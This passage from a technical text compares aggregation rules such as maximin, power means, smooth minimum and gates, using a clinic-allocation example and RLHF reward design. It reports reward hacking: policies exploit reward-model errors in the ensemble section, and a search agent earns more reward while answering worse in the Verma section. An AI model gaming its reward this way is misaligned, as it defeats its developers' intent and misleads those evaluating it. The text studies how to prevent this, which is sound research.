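The developer can avoid this by taking the tail over questions instead of answers. Each question's success rate is then a component, and the objective is the average of the lowest quarter of those rates, so improving on the hardest questions raises the objective directly. The model still needs an occasional success to learn from. Partial credit for partly correct answers would help, provided it is harder to earn by padding than by reasoning.

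## Maximizing the lowest score

Maximin ranks allocations by their lowest score alone, which is equivalent to using expected shortfall with the narrowest possible tail. The philosopher John Rawls defended a version of this rule for society's basic institutions, against Harsanyi's argument for maximizing the sum.

While A is the lowest clinic, the partial derivative of the minimum is 1 for A and 0 for the other three. No gain elsewhere can make up for a loss at A, and even the smallest gain at A outweighs any loss elsewhere that leaves the other clinics above it. At the present scores, B, C and D could also all fall to 30 without changing the objective, even if this helped nobody.

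### What equal scores cost

As in the pass-mark example, 436 units can bring every clinic to 48.4. Any allocation with a higher minimum would require more units than the authority has. The table compares this allocation with three others, including one of the several that maximize the plain sum.

| Allocation | A | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present scores | 30 | 48 | 60 | 60 | 198 |
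| All 40 new units to A | 40 | 48 | 60 | 60 | 208 |
| Maximin | 48.4 | 48.4 | 48.4 | 48.4 | 193.8 |
| Plain sum | 0 | 84 | 84 | 100 | 268 |

Maximin lowers the total by about 4 points even though the authority has 40 more units to spend. This is an example of levelling down, making outcomes more equal by lowering the better-off. The units taken from C and D raise A's score, but each point at A takes so many units that most of the benefit is lost. Compared with giving A all the new units, maximin lowers the combined score of C and D by 23.1 points and raises that of A and B by 8.9.

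Economists call the proportional loss in the total, compared with the allocation that maximizes the sum, the price of fairness. Here it is 28 percent. *Tight bounds for the price of fairness* (2025) traces the idea to Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, who in 2011 derived limits on how large the loss can be. If each of n parties could reach the same maximum with the whole budget, and any mixture of two feasible outcomes is also feasible, the loss under maximin is at most

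1 − 4n/(n + 1)².

That is 36 percent for four parties and 96 percent for a hundred. The loss can be larger if one party cannot reach the same maximum as the rest. If each point at A took 40 units instead of 4, maximin would put every clinic at 9.7, and the price of fairness would be 86 percent.

### When the worst-off clinic cannot improve

Now suppose that no amount of money can raise A above 40, perhaps because its patients have conditions that nobody can treat. The highest possible minimum is then 40, and maximin ranks every allocation that reaches it as equally good, including one that puts all four clinics at exactly 40 and leaves 76 units unspent. The lower scores at C and D now benefit nobody, but maximin gives the optimizer no reason to avoid them.

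Leximin does, because it breaks the tie by the next-lowest scores. The authority can find the leximin allocation in steps:

1. Raise all four clinics together until one can go no further. A stops at 40, and the four clinics have used 360 units.
2. Fix A at 40 and raise the other three together. Each point takes 5 units, so the remaining 76 add 15.2 points to each.
3. Stop, because the units have run out. The scores are 40, 55.2, 55.2 and 55.2.

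The total is 205.6, compared with 160 when everyone stays at 40. But leximin makes the same extreme trade-off at every rank. Once A's score is fixed, a gain of a tenth of a point at the second-lowest clinic outweighs any loss at the two clinics above it, as long as they still score higher.

Leximin is also awkward to use as a training objective, because no function can represent its ranking as a single number when scores are continuous. The optimizer has to solve a sequence of problems, as above, or treat nearby scores as equal.

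### Maximin for people who disagree

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce answers with high predicted reward. Usually a single reward model learns from everyone's comparisons. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) argues that using a single reward model neglects minorities, and proposes maximin instead.

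Their argument begins with what the reward model learns. If group u supplies a share η(u) of the comparisons, fitting one model to all of them recovers the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by those shares. A language model trained on that average is worse for group u than one trained for that group alone. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that the gap is at least

c × ε × (1 − η(u)).

The term ε is the distance between group u's preferences and those of a comparison group, minus the largest such distance for any other group. With two groups, it is the distance between their preferences. The constant c depends on the reward model and on how strongly training penalizes the language model for moving away from its starting point. If one group supplies 90 percent of the comparisons and the other 10 percent, the guaranteed gap is nine times as large for the minority as for the majority.

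Chakraborty and colleagues' impossibility result is a better argument against pooling people's preferences than for maximin. The gap is measured against a model tailored to one group. Maximin also produces one model for everybody, so it must leave a gap when groups want incompatible things. A designer who accepts the theorem could still learn separate reward models and add them up. The survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes work showing that under some conditions the best single model maximizes the average reward over types of user. Finding that model may require knowing who made each comparison, which developers often do not record.

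MaxMin-RLHF has a way around missing labels:

1. Start with several reward models, one for each supposed group.
2. Assign each person to the reward model that best predicts that person's choices.
3. Retrain each reward model on the people assigned to it, and repeat the assignment until it settles.
4. Calculate the average reward that the language model's answers earn from each group's reward model.
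5. Update the language model to raise the lowest of these averages, then return to step 4.

In a small test with GPT-2 and film reviews, 80 percent of the simulated users preferred positive text and 20 percent preferred short text. Training on a single reward produced positive but long text, while MaxMin-RLHF produced text that was both positive and short.

In a larger test with the 7-billion-parameter model Tulu2-7B, GPT-4 played users with contrasting preferences. As the ratio of majority to minority users rose from 1:1 to 10:1, a single reward model's accuracy on the minority's choices fell from 70.4 to 42 percent, worse than guessing. Its accuracy on the majority's choices rose from 66.8 to 71.6 percent. The next table gives the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the trained model to the original, for three pairs of groups.

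| Training | Pair 1, majority / minority | Pair 2, majority / minority | Pair 3, majority / minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5 / 60.0 | 54.5 / 56.0 | 57.8 / 55.6 |
| Single reward, users 1:1 | 56.0 / 52.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 55.9 / 52.6 |
| Single reward, users 10:1 | 55.1 / 45.1 | 54.0 / 46.0 | 56.0 / 45.0 |

The minority does far better under MaxMin-RLHF than under a single reward with a 10:1 ratio, and the majority does no worse. But MaxMin-RLHF appears to have learned from equal numbers of users in each group, so the 1:1 row is the fairer comparison. MaxMin-RLHF leads that row by only 1 to 8 points, measured on just 50 test prompts. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how maximin performs when the minority is small.

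### When one score is wrong

Maximin depends entirely on the accuracy of whichever score is lowest. Suppose the authority's survey underestimates clinic A's score by 10 points. The optimizer equalizes the reported scores at 44, which gives A a true score of 54 and leaves the other three at 44. The same error would not change how a plain sum ranks the allocations.

Random errors also distort the lowest score more as the number of components grows. If four clinics all have a true score of 48.4 and each measurement has a standard deviation of 5 points, the lowest reported score will average about 43. With a hundred such clinics, it will average about 36. The optimizer would then move resources to whichever clinic's survey had the largest downward error.

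Small groups are especially likely to have inaccurate scores. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) tested MaxMin-RLHF with fewer minority users. In a rerun of the film-review experiment, the minority had to supply about 20 percent of the data before it did roughly as well as the majority. In a variant where the minority wanted short, positive reviews, its average score fell from 0.673 to 0.590 when its share of the data fell from 20 percent to 1 percent. Maximin with the true rewards scored 0.808. The objective was the same in each case, so the shortfall came from the reward models.

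Mukherjee and colleagues' remedy is to use everyone's comparisons to learn features that all groups share, and to use each group's own data only to decide how much each feature matters to it. This raised the minority's score to 0.725 at a 20 percent share and 0.687 at 1 percent. The results were less consistent on grade-school mathematics, where the minority wanted step-by-step explanations. With a 5 percent minority, the new method's answers beat those of a model trained on the true rewards 25.3 percent of the time, compared with 4.9 percent for MaxMin-RLHF. With a 15 or 20 percent minority, MaxMin-RLHF did better. Borrowing data from the majority seems to help most when the minority has little data.

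Maximin also requires identifying the worst-off group. Mukherjee and colleagues calculate an amount of data that is enough to do this reliably. It grows roughly with the fourth power of 1/Δ, where Δ measures the gap between the worst-off group and the next, so halving the gap multiplies the amount by about 16. This is an upper limit on the data needed, and confusing two groups that are nearly equally badly off may do little harm.

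### Worst-group training and the average

The clinics suggest that protecting the lowest component should lower the average, but recent training results do not always show this. Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, divided mathematics problems into groups by how often the model had recently solved them. They then trained the model against an adversary that chooses how much weight each group gets:

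minimize over models, maximize over weights: Σ q_b L_b.

L_b is the average loss on group b, and the weights q_b are non-negative and sum to 1. An adversary free to choose the weights would put all the weight on the group with the highest loss, which makes this objective the same as maximin. Panaganti and colleagues soften the objective by making each group's weight grow exponentially with its recent loss, so other groups keep some weight.

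In a small study on competition problems, accuracy on the worst group was 33.9 percent with ordinary GRPO and 39.6 percent with the new method. An earlier form of worst-group training, with groups based on problem classes, reached 37.7 percent, but its weights became concentrated on about 12 groups, while the new method spread its weights over about 24.

Averages also rose. The researchers trained models of three sizes and tested each on six problem sets, and the reweighted version beat ordinary GRPO in all 18 comparisons. For the 4-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 72.1 to 75.8 percent on one standard set and from 30.5 to 41.0 percent on a set of olympiad problems. These figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they may somewhat overstate every method's accuracy.

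The most likely explanation is that ordinary training had slack, as many schools did under No Child Left Behind. It spends much of its computing on problems that the model already solves and learns little from. Moving that effort to harder problems gives up almost nothing, and skills learned on them can carry over to the rest. There is less room for this kind of gain when groups of people have conflicting preferences. Even so, the majority's win rate under MaxMin-RLHF was at most about a point below the best single-reward result.

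Maximizing the sum can also sacrifice a group unnecessarily. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) studies how to divide a limited amount of human feedback among groups of users, each with a minimum acceptable average. It proves that in some cases the available feedback could satisfy every group, yet every allocation that maximizes the overall mean leaves one group with almost nothing. Maximin would avoid that result, though a designer who knows each group's minimum could also set it as a constraint.

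### How someone draws the groups

Maximin protects whichever component scores lowest, so the choice of components determines what it can protect. Suppose the authority reports by region, with A and D in the east and B and C in the west, and maximizes the lower of the two regional averages. A gain at one clinic can then offset a loss at another in the same region. The optimizer raises D to 100, because each point there takes the fewest units, and brings both regional averages to 61.3. Clinic A falls from its present score of 30 to 22.7.

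Smaller groups would prevent this but make the other weaknesses worse. If the authority scored every patient separately, one patient with an untreatable illness could set the minimum for the whole system. Smaller groups also have noisier averages.

The results from mathematics training also depend on this choice. Panaganti and colleagues grouped problems by difficulty, and a problem changed groups as the model improved. Most of the extra weight went to problems at the edge of the model's ability, where it could learn fastest. This is a sensible way to teach mathematics, but it does not guarantee anything for a fixed group, such as all geometry problems or all questions from speakers of one language. A developer who wants to protect such a group has to define it and measure it separately.

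### Too little to learn from

The minimum depends only on the lowest component, so an optimizer that learns by small steps gets no information about the others. Improving the second-lowest clinic doesn't change the objective, even if that improvement would matter a great deal once A's score had risen. When several components are close to the minimum, the lowest one can also change from step to step, making the direction of training unstable.

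Pass-or-fail components are worse, because their minimum is 1 only when every component passes. If a model's answers each have an independent 80 percent chance of meeting each of 20 criteria, only about 1.2 percent of them meet all 20. In about 91 percent of sets of eight answers, every answer would receive a reward of 0 and GRPO would have no learning signal, as often happened with the single-group medical rubric. Maximizing the lowest per-criterion success rate, measured over many answers, avoids most of these ties, but the model still has to meet each criterion at least occasionally.

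### Taking the lowest of several reward models

A designer can also use the minimum for caution rather than fairness, by scoring each answer with several reward models and taking the lowest estimate of its quality. This guards against mistakes in the reward itself.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) calls maximizing the lowest score worst-case optimization. Suppose three reward models each give an honest answer 7 points, while a misleading answer fools one of them and gets 5, 5 and 14. The misleading answer has the higher mean, 8 to 7, but the honest answer has the higher minimum, 7 to 5. The minimum overestimates an answer only if every reward model does. The mean can overestimate an answer when only one does, and *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) describes how a language model trained on an average quickly finds answers that some but not all of the reward models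 overestimate.

Taking the minimum protects against a reward model that scores an answer too high, but not against one that scores it too low. If a good answer gets 9, 9 and 2, its minimum score is 2, below the honest answer above. Worst-case optimization therefore lets one model's unfairly low score rule out a good answer. Running several reward models also often requires more computation during training or use, as *UMM-RM* (2025) notes. Researchers still use the minimum, however. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies it to an ensemble in a method that learns from people's choices without training a separate reward model.

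*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) compared the minimum directly with the mean and found no clear advantage for the minimum. A very small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 grade-school mathematics problems, and five reward models were used to pick one answer per problem. The minimum picked a correct answer for 13 problems, the mean for 12 and the best single reward model for 9, out of 44 problems that had at least one correct answer available. Afrin and Shihab also measured how far the chosen answers' scores overstated their quality. On this measure, all five alternatives to the mean did worse than it, except a weighted average that accounted for how the models' errors were related. With so few correct answers and only one kind of task, the test could easily have missed a modest difference.

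Shared errors are a more basic limit. If J reward models have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, their mean is only as accurate as the mean of

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent models. In Afrin and Shihab's tests, four reward models were worth about 1.5 independent ones. The minimum has the same difficulty, because it needs at least one model that an answer does not fool. Afrin and Shihab prove that nobody can detect a fully shared error from the reward models' scores alone, since the scores would look the same if the answers really were that good. Detecting it takes an outside check, such as a program that verifies the answer.

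Adding every conceivable reward model does not solve this. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) points out that if the possible rewards have no limits, every policy that might do something absent from the data has an equally bad worst case. The minimum then does not distinguish a careful policy from a reckless one, so the designer has to decide which errors are plausible.

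Even if every reward model in the set is plausible, one that gives low scores to everything can determine the minimum. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that the worst-case value is not always the right benchmark. It uses regret instead, which is how far a policy falls short of the best possible result under each reward. A reward model that scores every policy low then has less influence, because no policy could have done much better.

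Regret works better for rival estimates of one quantity than for separate people. If clinic A cannot rise above 40 and the other three could each reach 100, minimizing the largest shortfall leaves every clinic 24.9 points below its own maximum. The other three end at 75.1, and A, which has the least room to improve, falls to 15.1.

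## Rules between the sum and the minimum

The plain sum puts clinic A at 0, and maximin takes more points from C and D than it adds at A and B. A health authority that dislikes both results can choose a rule that trades points one for one between clinics with equal scores, but gives up more of one clinic's points for each point gained at the other as the other falls behind. Power means are the standard family of such rules. AI developers also use several related rules, including gates that count some criteria only when an answer meets others.

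### The power mean's exchange rate

For n scores above zero, the power mean with parameter p is

M = ((x₁ᵖ + … + xₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p).

The formula has no value at p = 0, so its limit there, the geometric mean, takes its place. That is the nth root of the product of the scores. The partial derivative of M is

∂M/∂xᵢ = (1/n) × (M/xᵢ)^(1 − p).

The exchange rate is the ratio of two such derivatives, so n and M cancel:

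exchange rate = (xⱼ/xᵢ)^(1 − p).

Suppose component i scores 1 and component j scores 4. A small gain in i offsets a loss in j that is equally large at p = 1, 4 times as large at p = 0 and 16 times as large at p = −1. For a given p, this multiple depends only on the ratio of the two scores, so it is the same for scores of 10 and 40.

Large losses are still possible. If the other three clinics could all reach 100, A could fall from 30 to 5.2 without lowering the geometric mean, or to 17.4 without lowering the mean at p = −1. If scores had no upper limit, then under the geometric mean, large enough gains elsewhere could make up for any fall that left A above zero. With a negative p, gains elsewhere could make up for only a limited fall. At p = −1, the mean of four scores is always less than four times the lowest one, so if A fell below 11.4, no scores at the other clinics could bring the mean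 back to its present 45.7.

### The four clinics under a power mean

The optimizer moves units between two clinics until the exchange rate equals the ratio of the units they need to gain a point, or until one of them reaches the end of the scale. A point at A takes four times as many units as a point at D. Under the geometric mean, the optimizer would stop when D scored four times as much as A. At p = −1, it stops when D scores twice as much, because the exchange rate is then 2² = 4.

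| p | A | B and C, each | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (one of several solutions) | 0 | 84 | 100 | 268 |
| 0.5 | 16.8 | 67.2 | 100 | 251.2 |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 28 | 56 | 100 | 240 |
| −1 | 37.4 | 52.9 | 74.8 | 218 |
| −5 | 44.7 | 50.2 | 56.3 | 201.5 |
| Minus infinity (maximin) | 48.4 | 48.4 | 48.4 | 193.8 |

The geometric mean still lowers A's score by 2 points, although A is the worst-off clinic and the authority has 40 more units to spend. This happens because the rule equalizes spending rather than scores. An equal split would give each clinic 109 units, but D needs only 100 to reach the top of the scale, so the other three get 112 each, and A now uses 120. A clinic that is expensive to improve can therefore lose under a rule that favours low-scoring clinics. In this example, A keeps its 30 points only if p is about −0.17 or lower.

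Power means can reliably put A at 40, which the weighted sum could not do. In a weighted geometric mean, each clinic's share of the budget equals its share of the total weight, unless its score reaches 100. With a weight of 1.74 on A and 1 on each of the others, A scores 40, B and C score 46 each, and D scores 92. A slightly different weight would change these scores only slightly.

### How averse to inequality

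The economist Anthony Atkinson used the same family in 1970 to measure income inequality. His inequality-aversion parameter, ε, equals 1 − p. He asked what income, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual distribution. For the clinics' present scores with ε = 1, the equivalent equal score is their geometric mean, 47.7. Their ordinary mean is 49.5, so by this standard the authority could give up 3.6 percent of the total for perfect equality without being worse off.

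One can estimate a person's ε from the leakage they would accept. In the leaky-bucket example, Okun would take up to $2.50 from the rich family for each dollar that reached a poor one. The rich family had nine times the income, so for a small transfer 9^ε = 2.5 and ε is about 0.42. An authority with the same aversion would cut clinic A to about 13. This level of aversion would not protect a clinic where each point takes four times as many units as at D, even though Okun's answer sounds generous to the poor.

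Any p below 1 fits the prioritarian view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. That view alone doesn't determine the value of p, and the table shows how much the results depend on that value.

### Gains from a starting point

The geometric mean ranks allocations in the same order as the product of the scores. In John Nash's theory of bargaining, the parties maximize a similar product, but each factor is a party's gain over what it would get if negotiations failed. If dᵢ is clinic i's fallback score, the Nash product is

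(x₁ − d₁) × (x₂ − d₂) × … × (xₙ − dₙ).

With every fallback at zero, this is the product of the scores, and A loses 2 points. With the current scores as fallbacks, the optimizer gives each clinic 10 of the 40 new units, and the scores become 32.5, 53, 65 and 70. No clinic loses, because the rule requires every score to exceed its fallback.

This protection reduces the total to 220.5, compared with 240 under the geometric mean, and lets a clinic that has always had too much keep it. It also gives clinics a reason to argue for higher fallbacks. If C could persuade the authority that its fallback was 65, it would have a claim to the units needed to reach 65 before anyone divided the rest.

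### Zeros, negative scores and shifted scales

If one clinic scores 0, the geometric mean is 0 whatever the others score. An optimizer that can raise that clinic's score will accept almost any loss at the other clinics to do so. If the score is stuck at 0, every allocation ties, so the geometric mean no longer discourages the optimizer from sacrificing the other three clinics. Power means with a negative p also approach 0 as any one score approaches 0. Those with p between 0 and 1 stay positive if any other clinic scores above 0, because a zero adds nothing to the sum inside the brackets.

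Negative scores cause worse problems. The product of −2 and −3 is 6, the same as the product of 2 and 3, so a naive program could reward making two components bad at once. For most values of p, a negative number raised to the power p isn't a real number.

A programmer can avoid these failures by adding a small constant to every score, but the size of the constant then determines the exchange rate near zero. If one clinic scores 0 and another 60, adding 1 to both makes the rate 61, while adding 0.01 makes it about 6,000. A large constant removes most of the protection. If the authority reported the same clinics on a scale from 100 to 200, the geometric mean would put A at 100, B and C at 184 and D at 200, which is the allocation the plain sum chooses.

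Multiplying one clinic's scores by a constant does not change how the geometric mean ranks allocations. This is useful when components have different units, as long as everyone agrees where zero lies. The geometric mean favours the lowest component, as it should, but when that component is near zero, the others can count for little. The redesigned Human Development Index, which used a geometric mean, put a tiny value on a year of life in Zimbabwe because the country's income was close to the bottom of its scale.

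The smooth minimum avoids these difficulties with zero. It is

−(1/k) × log(e^(−kx₁) + … + e^(−kxₙ)),

and its exchange rate is e^(k(xⱼ − xᵢ)), which depends on the difference between two scores instead of their ratio. Adding the same constant to every score therefore changes nothing, and negative scores are allowed. Changing the units does matter, because it has the same effect as changing k. With k = 0.1, the clinics end at 43.8, 50.8, 50.8 and 57.7. A larger k would bring them closer together.

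Some soft maximin functions treat gains and losses differently. SFELLA, for example, sums log(x + 1) for each component above zero and 1 − e^(−x) for each component below it. When all components are above zero, it ranks outcomes as a geometric mean would after adding 1 to every score. When all are below zero, it ranks them as a smooth minimum with k = 1 would. If one component is at −3 and another is at 3, offsetting a small loss in the first takes a gain about 80 times as large in the second.

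Under SFELLA, a gain can in principle make up for any loss, since the logarithm has no upper limit, but the gain needed to offset a severe loss is too large to occur in practice. A component at −5 subtracts 147 from the total, and another component would have to reach about 10⁶⁴ to add as much. Near zero, SFELLA is almost a plain sum, so an optimizer can trade slight harms for slight benefits nearly one for one. The protection SFELLA gives therefore depends on what the designer counts as zero and how large one unit is.

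### Molecules with several requirements

*C-MORAL* tests a geometric mean and a smooth minimum on language models that redesign drug molecules. Each task involves three to five properties, such as heart toxicity. The model has to improve every deficient property by a set margin and keep the others within a tolerance. The success rate is the share of molecules that meet both requirements.

The researchers trained a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with GRPO and with GDPO, a variant that standardizes each property's score within a group of answers before combining the scores. Standardized scores are often negative, so the researchers could not use the geometric mean with GDPO and used a smooth minimum with k = 1 instead. When two properties are two standard deviations apart, the smooth minimum's exchange rate between them is about 7.4. The researchers also tried passing each property's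 score through a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that maps it to a value between 0 and 1.

| Training | Success rate | Similarity to the original molecule |
|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuned model) | 33.7% | 0.58 |
| GRPO, arithmetic mean | 24.2% | 0.35 |
| GRPO, geometric mean | 39.7% | 0.58 |
| GRPO, geometric mean and sigmoid | 48.9% | 0.59 |
| GDPO, arithmetic mean | 9.5% | 0.28 |
| GDPO, smooth minimum | 37.3% | 0.57 |
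| GDPO, smooth minimum and sigmoid | 47.0% | 0.59 |

Training on the arithmetic mean made the model worse at its task than no reinforcement learning. The model also produced molecules much less similar to the originals, which matters because chemists usually want to keep a promising core structure. The arithmetic mean thus sacrificed more of the properties in the reward and also did more damage to similarity, which the reward formula does not include.

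These differences are large, but they don't fully isolate the effect of aggregation. The ablation has no run that combines the arithmetic mean with the sigmoid, so part of the arithmetic mean's failure may come from properties with wide numerical ranges dominating the average. The success rate also requires every property to meet its target, which favours rules that do the same. The same kind of software predicted the properties for both training and testing, so a model could score well by exploiting the predictor's mistakes.

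*C-MORAL* attributes the arithmetic mean's failure to the shape of the Pareto frontier, which it says typically curves inward for competing drug properties. This is plausible, though a straight frontier would also drive a sum to its extremes, as it did with the clinics. A geometric mean can select a compromise where the frontier curves inward, but only if the curve is shallow enough. For the two clinics that shared a surgeon, dividing the week gives 45 at each clinic and a geometric mean of 45, while full-time work at one gives 100 and 0 and a geometric mean of 0. If full-time work at one clinic left the other at 25 instead, its geometric mean would be 50, which is higher than the divided week's 45.

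### Making a sum behave like "and"

Developers can get much the same protection by transforming each reward before adding. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derived a transformation for reward models that learn from people's choices between pairs of answers. In such models, the difference between two answers' rewards is the logarithm of the odds that a person would prefer one to the other. The method picks a reference answer for each property and calls an answer good if people would prefer it to the reference. The probability that an answer is good on property i is σ(rᵢ − rᵢ*), where r is its reward, r* is the reference's reward and σ is the sigmoid function. The new objective is

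log σ(r₁ − r₁*) + … + log σ(rₙ − rₙ*).

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the sum ranks answers by the geometric mean of their probabilities. If the judgements on different properties are independent for a given answer, the sum is also the logarithm of the probability that the answer is good on all of them.

Two answers to the same request are meant to be both helpful and harmless. The first has a 90 percent chance of beating the reference on each property. The second has a 45 percent chance on one and a 99 percent chance on the other. Their raw rewards have the same sum, so training on that sum favours neither. But the first has an 81 percent chance of being good on both properties and the second only about 45 percent, so the transformed sum favours the first by a factor of 1.8.

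The transformation also removes most of the incentive to improve answers that are already good. If training weighs reward and drift from the original model equally, raising an answer's chance of beating the reference from 99 to 99.9 percent makes the model about ten times as likely to give that answer under the raw reward, but only 1.01 times as likely under the transformed reward. Wang and colleagues trained a small PaLM 2 model to be helpful and harmless and found that the transformed sum did substantially better than the raw sum at every strength of the penalty for drift. Training on the raw sum usually made the model worse on one of the two properties.

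The protection weakens when an answer is bad on every property. In terms of the raw rewards, the exchange rate between properties i and j is the probability of failing on i divided by the probability of failing on j. For the second answer above, it is 0.55/0.01, or 55. But if an answer has a 5 percent chance of being good on one property and a 1 percent chance on another, the rate is close to 1, and the optimizer can trade the two almost as freely as under a plain sum. The choice of reference therefore matters. Wang and colleagues set the helpfulness reference at the 85th percentile of the original model's answers, so most answers start below it.

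### Gates on essential criteria

A power mean treats all components alike, but a designer may think that some matter only if others are satisfied. For example, a good explanation adds little to a wrong answer. A gate expresses this by multiplying the reward for the optional components by a measure of success on the essential component.

*StructReward* (2026) gives a model that reasons about images 0.10 for the correct format and 0.25 for the right final answer. It adds up to about 0.86 for reasoning steps that match a reference, but multiplies that amount by 0 if the final answer is wrong. The model can therefore neglect its reasoning and still earn 0.35, about 29 percent of the full reward, if its format and answer are right. If its answer is wrong, it earns at most 0.10, even with flawless steps.

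*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* gates a longer list. Its rubrics divide criteria into essential and additional ones, and the reward is

m_content × m_format × Σ wₖsₖ,

where sₖ is the score on criterion k, from 0 to 1, and wₖ is its weight. The content gate is 0 if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more score at least 0.5 but less than 1. Otherwise it is 1. The format gate is 0 for violations such as endless repetition. An answer may therefore fall somewhat short on one essential criterion and make up the difference with additional ones, but a second shortfall costs it everything.

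The scores in this formula are relative because the method stretches each criterion's scores within the group of answers before applying the gate, which enlarges small differences. If all eight answers score between 0.92 and 0.99 on two essential criteria, and both ranges lie above the method's threshold, the lowest score on each becomes 0.5. An answer with 0.92 on both then has two partial scores and earns nothing, even though it nearly satisfies both criteria. Stretching gives the optimizer differences to learn from, but the gate then enforces no fixed standard.

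Compared with rewarding only the final answer, the full system raised the average over 15 visual benchmarks on three training sets, from 76.4 to 77.7, from 76.4 to 78.1 and from 77.4 to 78.2. These gains are weak evidence for the gate, because the system also used detailed rubrics, stretched scores and a specially trained judge, and the ablations tested the judge without removing the gate.

### A search agent that earned more by answering worse

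*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), one practitioner's book about training models on one or a few graphics processors, describes a gate that replaced a failed sum. The book's search agent, a 4-billion-parameter model, answers factual questions by looking up passages in a fixed collection.

Rewarding only correctness had led the agent to answer from memory when it should have searched, so Verma replaced that reward with a sum of five parts. The main part was F1, which scores the word overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one from 0 to 1. The reward added points for grounding, or basing the answer on the retrieved text, and subtracted points for the number of searches, repeated searches and malformed commands. Every part counted whether or not the answer was right.

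By step 1,000 the training score was about 0.50 and grounding had reached about 88 percent. But exact match, the share of answers identical to the correct one, had fallen from about 26.8 percent at step 500 to about 19.9 percent. At step 1,302 the run collapsed into overlong, truncated output. Verma suspected the length limit and doubled it, but the run collapsed again at step 1,416.

The repair was to multiply the other four parts by a function of F1:

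reward = F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × (grounding − penalties).

The multiplier is 0 for a wrong answer, 0.31 when F1 is one half and 0.73 when the answer is fully right, so grounding can no longer make up for a wrong answer. Verma reports that the reward hacking stopped.

The formula introduces two gaps. Because it applies the gate to the penalties as well as the bonus, a wrong answer can use any number of searches without being penalized. And if a right answer's penalties exceed its grounding bonus by more than 1.37, it scores lower than an entirely wrong answer. Keeping the penalties outside the gate would close both gaps only if the penalties were small, since a large penalty on every answer could teach the agent to stop searching.

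A smooth gate has an advantage over a hard one, which jumps from 0 to 1, because it gives different rewards to answers that are partly right. Verma argues for a smooth gate because a hard one would make the reward non-differentiable, but that matters less than it seems, since GRPO compares rewards between answers and never differentiates them. Verma notes that no gate helps if nearly all answers are wrong, because the optional parts then almost never count.

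In a later run, Verma removed the gate from the final version of the training method. The agent performed worse and declined, but the run did not collapse, so the linear sum was not enough by itself to cause the earlier collapse, although it may have contributed. A run that used F1 as the only reward did collapse, with the agent issuing many useless searches, and Verma stopped it at about step 600. Verma has no complete runs that remove the smaller parts one at a time, because one ran out of memory, another was paused and a third had not started.

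The measurements are also noisy. Verma calculates that if repeated runs have a standard deviation of 5 points, it takes about 16 runs of each version to establish a 5-point difference and about 99 to establish a 2-point one. Two evaluations of the same final model, each with 500 questions per data set, gave averages of 30.8 and 23.1 percent. This 7.7-point gap, which Verma had not explained, is larger than the fall in exact match that revealed the reward hacking. A single run is enough to show that a linear reward can rise while accuracy falls, which agrees with the larger medical experiment, but not how often this happens or how much of the improvement came from the gate.

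### Credit that depends on other credit

Criteria in a rubric may depend on different conditions, so one gate for the whole answer is too crude. For example, credit for using evidence should depend on the facts being right, while a penalty for leaving out a medical caution should apply only if the answer gives medical advice. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* uses the term "false credit propagation" for counting a reward or penalty whose condition does not hold.

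Its method, GEAR, starts with a graph that links each criterion to the criteria it depends on. A language model draws the graph once for each question, before training. Let pᵢ be the judge's score for criterion i, from 0 to 1. GEAR replaces it with

qᵢ = pᵢ × the product of (qⱼ + (1 − qⱼ)λ) over every criterion j that i depends on.

The factor λ is the share of the credit that remains if the condition fails completely. It is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one and 0 for a condition that decides whether the criterion applies. The reward is then a weighted sum of the adjusted scores.

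Suppose an answer scores 0.9 for using evidence and 0.3 for getting the facts right, and the facts are a strong prerequisite for the evidence score. The evidence score becomes 0.9 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2), or about 0.40. If both criteria have a weight of 1, the exchange rate between facts and evidence rises from 1 to 3.9, because better facts now raise the credit for evidence as well as earning their own.

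The researchers compared GEAR with a flat sum and with a hard gate that used the same graph but cancelled credit completely. They trained two models on medical, writing and legal rubrics, with three runs for each version.

| Rule | Qwen2.5-7B, average score | Llama-3.1-8B, average score |
|---|---|---|
| Flat sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Hard gate | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

The hard gate did worse than no gate, probably because the judge makes mistakes and one wrong verdict on a prerequisite cancels everything that depends on it. In 300 human-labelled cases, the hard gate kept only 23 percent of the credit that should have counted, while GEAR kept 65 percent. GEAR also reduced undeserved credit and penalties from 0.082 under the flat sum to 0.010. These results are a reason for caution about the strict gate in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, which relies on its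 judge being right about every essential criterion.

The results also depended on which criteria the graph connected. On the medical rubrics, the real graph gave 62.9, the flat sum 56.7, and a graph with random connections 55.8. The formula for combining several prerequisites mattered less. Replacing the product with their geometric mean, their arithmetic mean or the best-supported prerequisite alone gave average scores between 68.8 and 70.5 on Qwen2.5-7B, all above the flat sum.

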